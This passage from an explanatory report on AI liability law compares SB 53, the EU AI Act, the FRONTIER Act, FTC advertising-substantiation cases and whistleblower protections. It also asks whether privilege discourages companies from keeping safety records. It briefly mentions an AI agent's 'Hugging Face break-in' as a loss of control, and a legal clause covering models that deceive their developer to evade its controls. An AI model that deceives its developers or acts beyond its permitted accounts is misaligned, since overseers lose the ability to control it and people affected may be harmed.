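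| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Those training models with more than 10²⁵ operations, by presumption | Technical documentation, model evaluations, incident reports | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
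| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; larger companies have more duties | Reports on new models, incident reports within 72 hours, outside audits | $1 million per violation per day | Bill in Congress |

Illinois' SB 315 adds yearly outside audits, which SB 53 doesn't require.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them for not following it. They also face penalties for failing to publish or send a required document, or for making a prohibited false statement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Since developers write their own frameworks, they can limit their exposure by promising little, as suppliers can under Utah's chatbot law. SB 53 exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer relying on this exemption would need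 to show what it knew at the time, and dated test records would be the obvious evidence. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years.

Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some categories of reportable incident to incidents that cause actual harm, and made assessments of internal models confidential. Under the final law, losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore probably count only under a separate clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

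A $1 million penalty may also be too small to change what a developer writes down. In the earlier calculation, records that gave the hospital group a 50% chance of winning added $8 million to the developer's expected bill under a negligence rule. A developer that considered only the money would rather pay the penalty than create such records.

California has since tried to improve the supply of auditors. AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

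The EU's fines are much larger. The European Commission can ask for a model's technical documentation and fine the developer for refusing or giving an incomplete or misleading answer. A developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover could owe $600 million. Makers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or education, will have to keep their technical documentation for ten years, but the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027 at the earliest. Axios reports that enforcement of the EU's AI Act has begun with simpler duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

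### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would cover more incidents than SB 53, because losing control of a model would count even if nobody got hurt. Its duties grow with the size of the company:

- Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model, and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce.
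- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed reviewer, which would report at least every six months.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the reviewer to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't read a bad report first and ask for changes. The reviewer would also have to describe any limits on its access.

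If a court imposed the maximum daily penalty, a developer that saved $8 million by not publishing a required report would lose those savings in eight days.

The bill's fines appear not to cover all of its record-keeping rules, however. A developer would have to keep its yearly audit report for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years, and could be fined for not doing so. Very large developers would also have to keep the licensed reviewers' reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but the list of clauses that carry a fine omits this requirement. The list does include a clause about state attorneys general that places no duty on developers, so this looks like a drafting mistake. As written, the government could seek a court order to make a developer keep these records, but apparently could not seek a fine if the developer destroyed them.

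Another weakness is that the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents starts only when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has happened. In the Hugging Face case, the longest delay came before OpenAI noticed anything, so the deadline would not have shortened it. A developer that monitors its agents badly would also have fewer incidents to report, so legislators would need to impose a separate duty to monitor.

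The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers covering outside audits, incident reporting or the disclosure of serious risks. According to Trahan's office, it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). States could still enforce laws that don't single out AI developers, so the hospital group could still sue for negligence and California could presumably bring its nuisance claim.

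Trahan has since changed her approach. On 19 November, she released an outline that would let states keep laws that give more protection than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her office has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers.

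### Evidence before advertising

Frontier model laws focus on catastrophes, so they do little about ordinary claims, such as that an agent will stay inside its user's accounts. Consumer protection law covers these. Since a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about a product before making it.

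How much evidence a company needs depends on the product, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider adequate. If a company cites tests in an advertisement, it must have at least those tests.

This rule gives developers a stronger reason to test than most compensation rules do, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that the claim was false. If the hospital agent's developer advertised its filter without testing it, the developer would break the rule as soon as it ran the ad, even if the filter worked perfectly. Its lack of records would count against it, though in a negligence case this might help it.

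The FTC has applied the rule to several AI companies:

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision (2024) | Its facial recognition had no racial or gender bias | It lacked evidence for the claim |
| DoNotPay (2024) | Its service could replace a human lawyer | It had not tested whether its output matched a lawyer's |
| Workado (2025) | Its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text |

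All three cases ended in settlements. DoNotPay paid $193,000. Workado has to keep the evidence behind any future claims about how well its products work. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but breaking a settlement order can cost it more than $50,000 per violation. None of the three companies trains frontier models, so the cases don't show how much evidence the FTC would expect for a claim that a model can't help someone build a weapon.

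In September 2026, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC has also proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the agency has no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

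State officials have similar powers. California's attorney general can require a company to produce the facts behind an advertising claim, but private claimants can't, because a California appeal court held in 2003 that they must prove the claim false themselves. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, partly over assurances that ChatGPT was safe, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Later that month, 42 attorneys general demanded OpenAI's documents on matters such as health data, children and company policies (Lyn, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, 2026).

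A developer can avoid the reasonable basis rule by making no specific claims. It might delete the sentence about its filter and call its agent "designed with safety in mind", which gives a regulator little to test. The rule therefore works best alongside a law like SB 53 that requires developers to publish something specific. The reasonable basis rule may also not cover a technical report that customers never read, because the FTC has to show that a claim would matter to them.

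### Employees who know what is missing

An employee may know that a team ran a test in March and that the safety case omits the result. If the team wrote nothing down, the employee's testimony may be the only evidence.

SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to regulators or to their employer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that an employee who suffers retaliation, such as dismissal, can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

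SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing serious safety risks, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. It would not protect an outside tester who found the fault in the hospital agent's filter. It might not protect an employee either, because a $20 million loss is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. However, California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a suspected legal violation.

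SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Even 30% of the maximum $1 million penalty under SB 53 would be $300,000, which might not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk her career.

Companies also have less visible ways to discourage employees from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened former employees with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after press reports. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it would not protect an employee whose company identifies them as the source.

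### Why companies might write less

The best evidence that companies keep damaging facts out of their records comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators.

Researchers have found that lawyers often take charge of the response to a security breach because legal privilege may keep their communications confidential. If a lawyer hires the investigators, the company can argue that their report is part of its legal defence and refuse to hand it over. To strengthen this argument, lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, limit their contact with the company's own staff, and restrict who can read their conclusions. Lawyers also frequently refuse to give written findings to insurers or regulators,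 and increasingly ask investigators not to write a final report.

These habits make it harder for the company to repair its security and deprive insurers of the information they need to learn which precautions work. Interviews can't show how common each practice is, and AI companies may behave differently. OpenAI, for example, published its findings about Hugging Face. But the same law firms may well advise AI developers after an accident.

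Lawyers prefer that companies not write a report, partly because legal privilege may not keep it confidential. After hackers stole data on about 100 million people from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020, a court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons. Privilege also protects communications but not the underlying facts, so a company can't hide its original logs by sending them to a lawyer.

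With the odds from the first hospital calculation, a reassuring report saves the developer $6 million after an accident, while a damaging one costs it $4 million. If the other side will see the report either way, the developer can expect to gain from commissioning it only if the chance of a reassuring result is above 40%.

If privilege is certain to hold, the developer can commission the report, show the court a good result and withhold a bad one. Investigating would cost it only the investigators' fee, so privilege could encourage more investigations. But the hospital group would see only the reassuring reports, and American courts generally don't let a jury treat a claim of privilege as a sign of guilt.

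### The case that good records protect careful companies

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. It cites research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that comprehensive records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. The paper adds that strict rules on documenting software in aviation have reduced uncertainty about liability without stopping innovation.

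The absence of an industry standard may not protect an AI developer from liability. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat's owner liable for not having a working radio, although most tugboats didn't have one. The radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. An AI developer could likewise be negligent for skipping a cheap test that its competitors also skip. A record of why it chose its tests would help it explain its decisions.

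This argument is convincing for a company that expects good news. In the example, a developer with a 90% chance of a reassuring report gains $5 million on average by commissioning a public one, while a developer with a 20% chance loses $2 million. The cybersecurity interviews and the nuclear research are therefore compatible, because careful companies benefit from documentation that would hurt careless ones. But a company often doesn't know which kind it is until it investigates, and its lawyers may prefer not to investigate.

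Formal paperwork doesn't guarantee that a developer will want to know about safety problems. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where companies followed formal compliance procedures while deliberately overlooking uncomfortable facts.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose that the law keep a company's investigation of an incident confidential, whether or not a lawyer commissioned it, so that engineers could write frankly about what went wrong. In return, the company would have to disclose specific evidence and analysis about the incident. In the hospital case, the developer could keep its engineers' recommendations private, but it would have to give the group the agent's logs, the filter's settings and the results of every test with a borrowed password.
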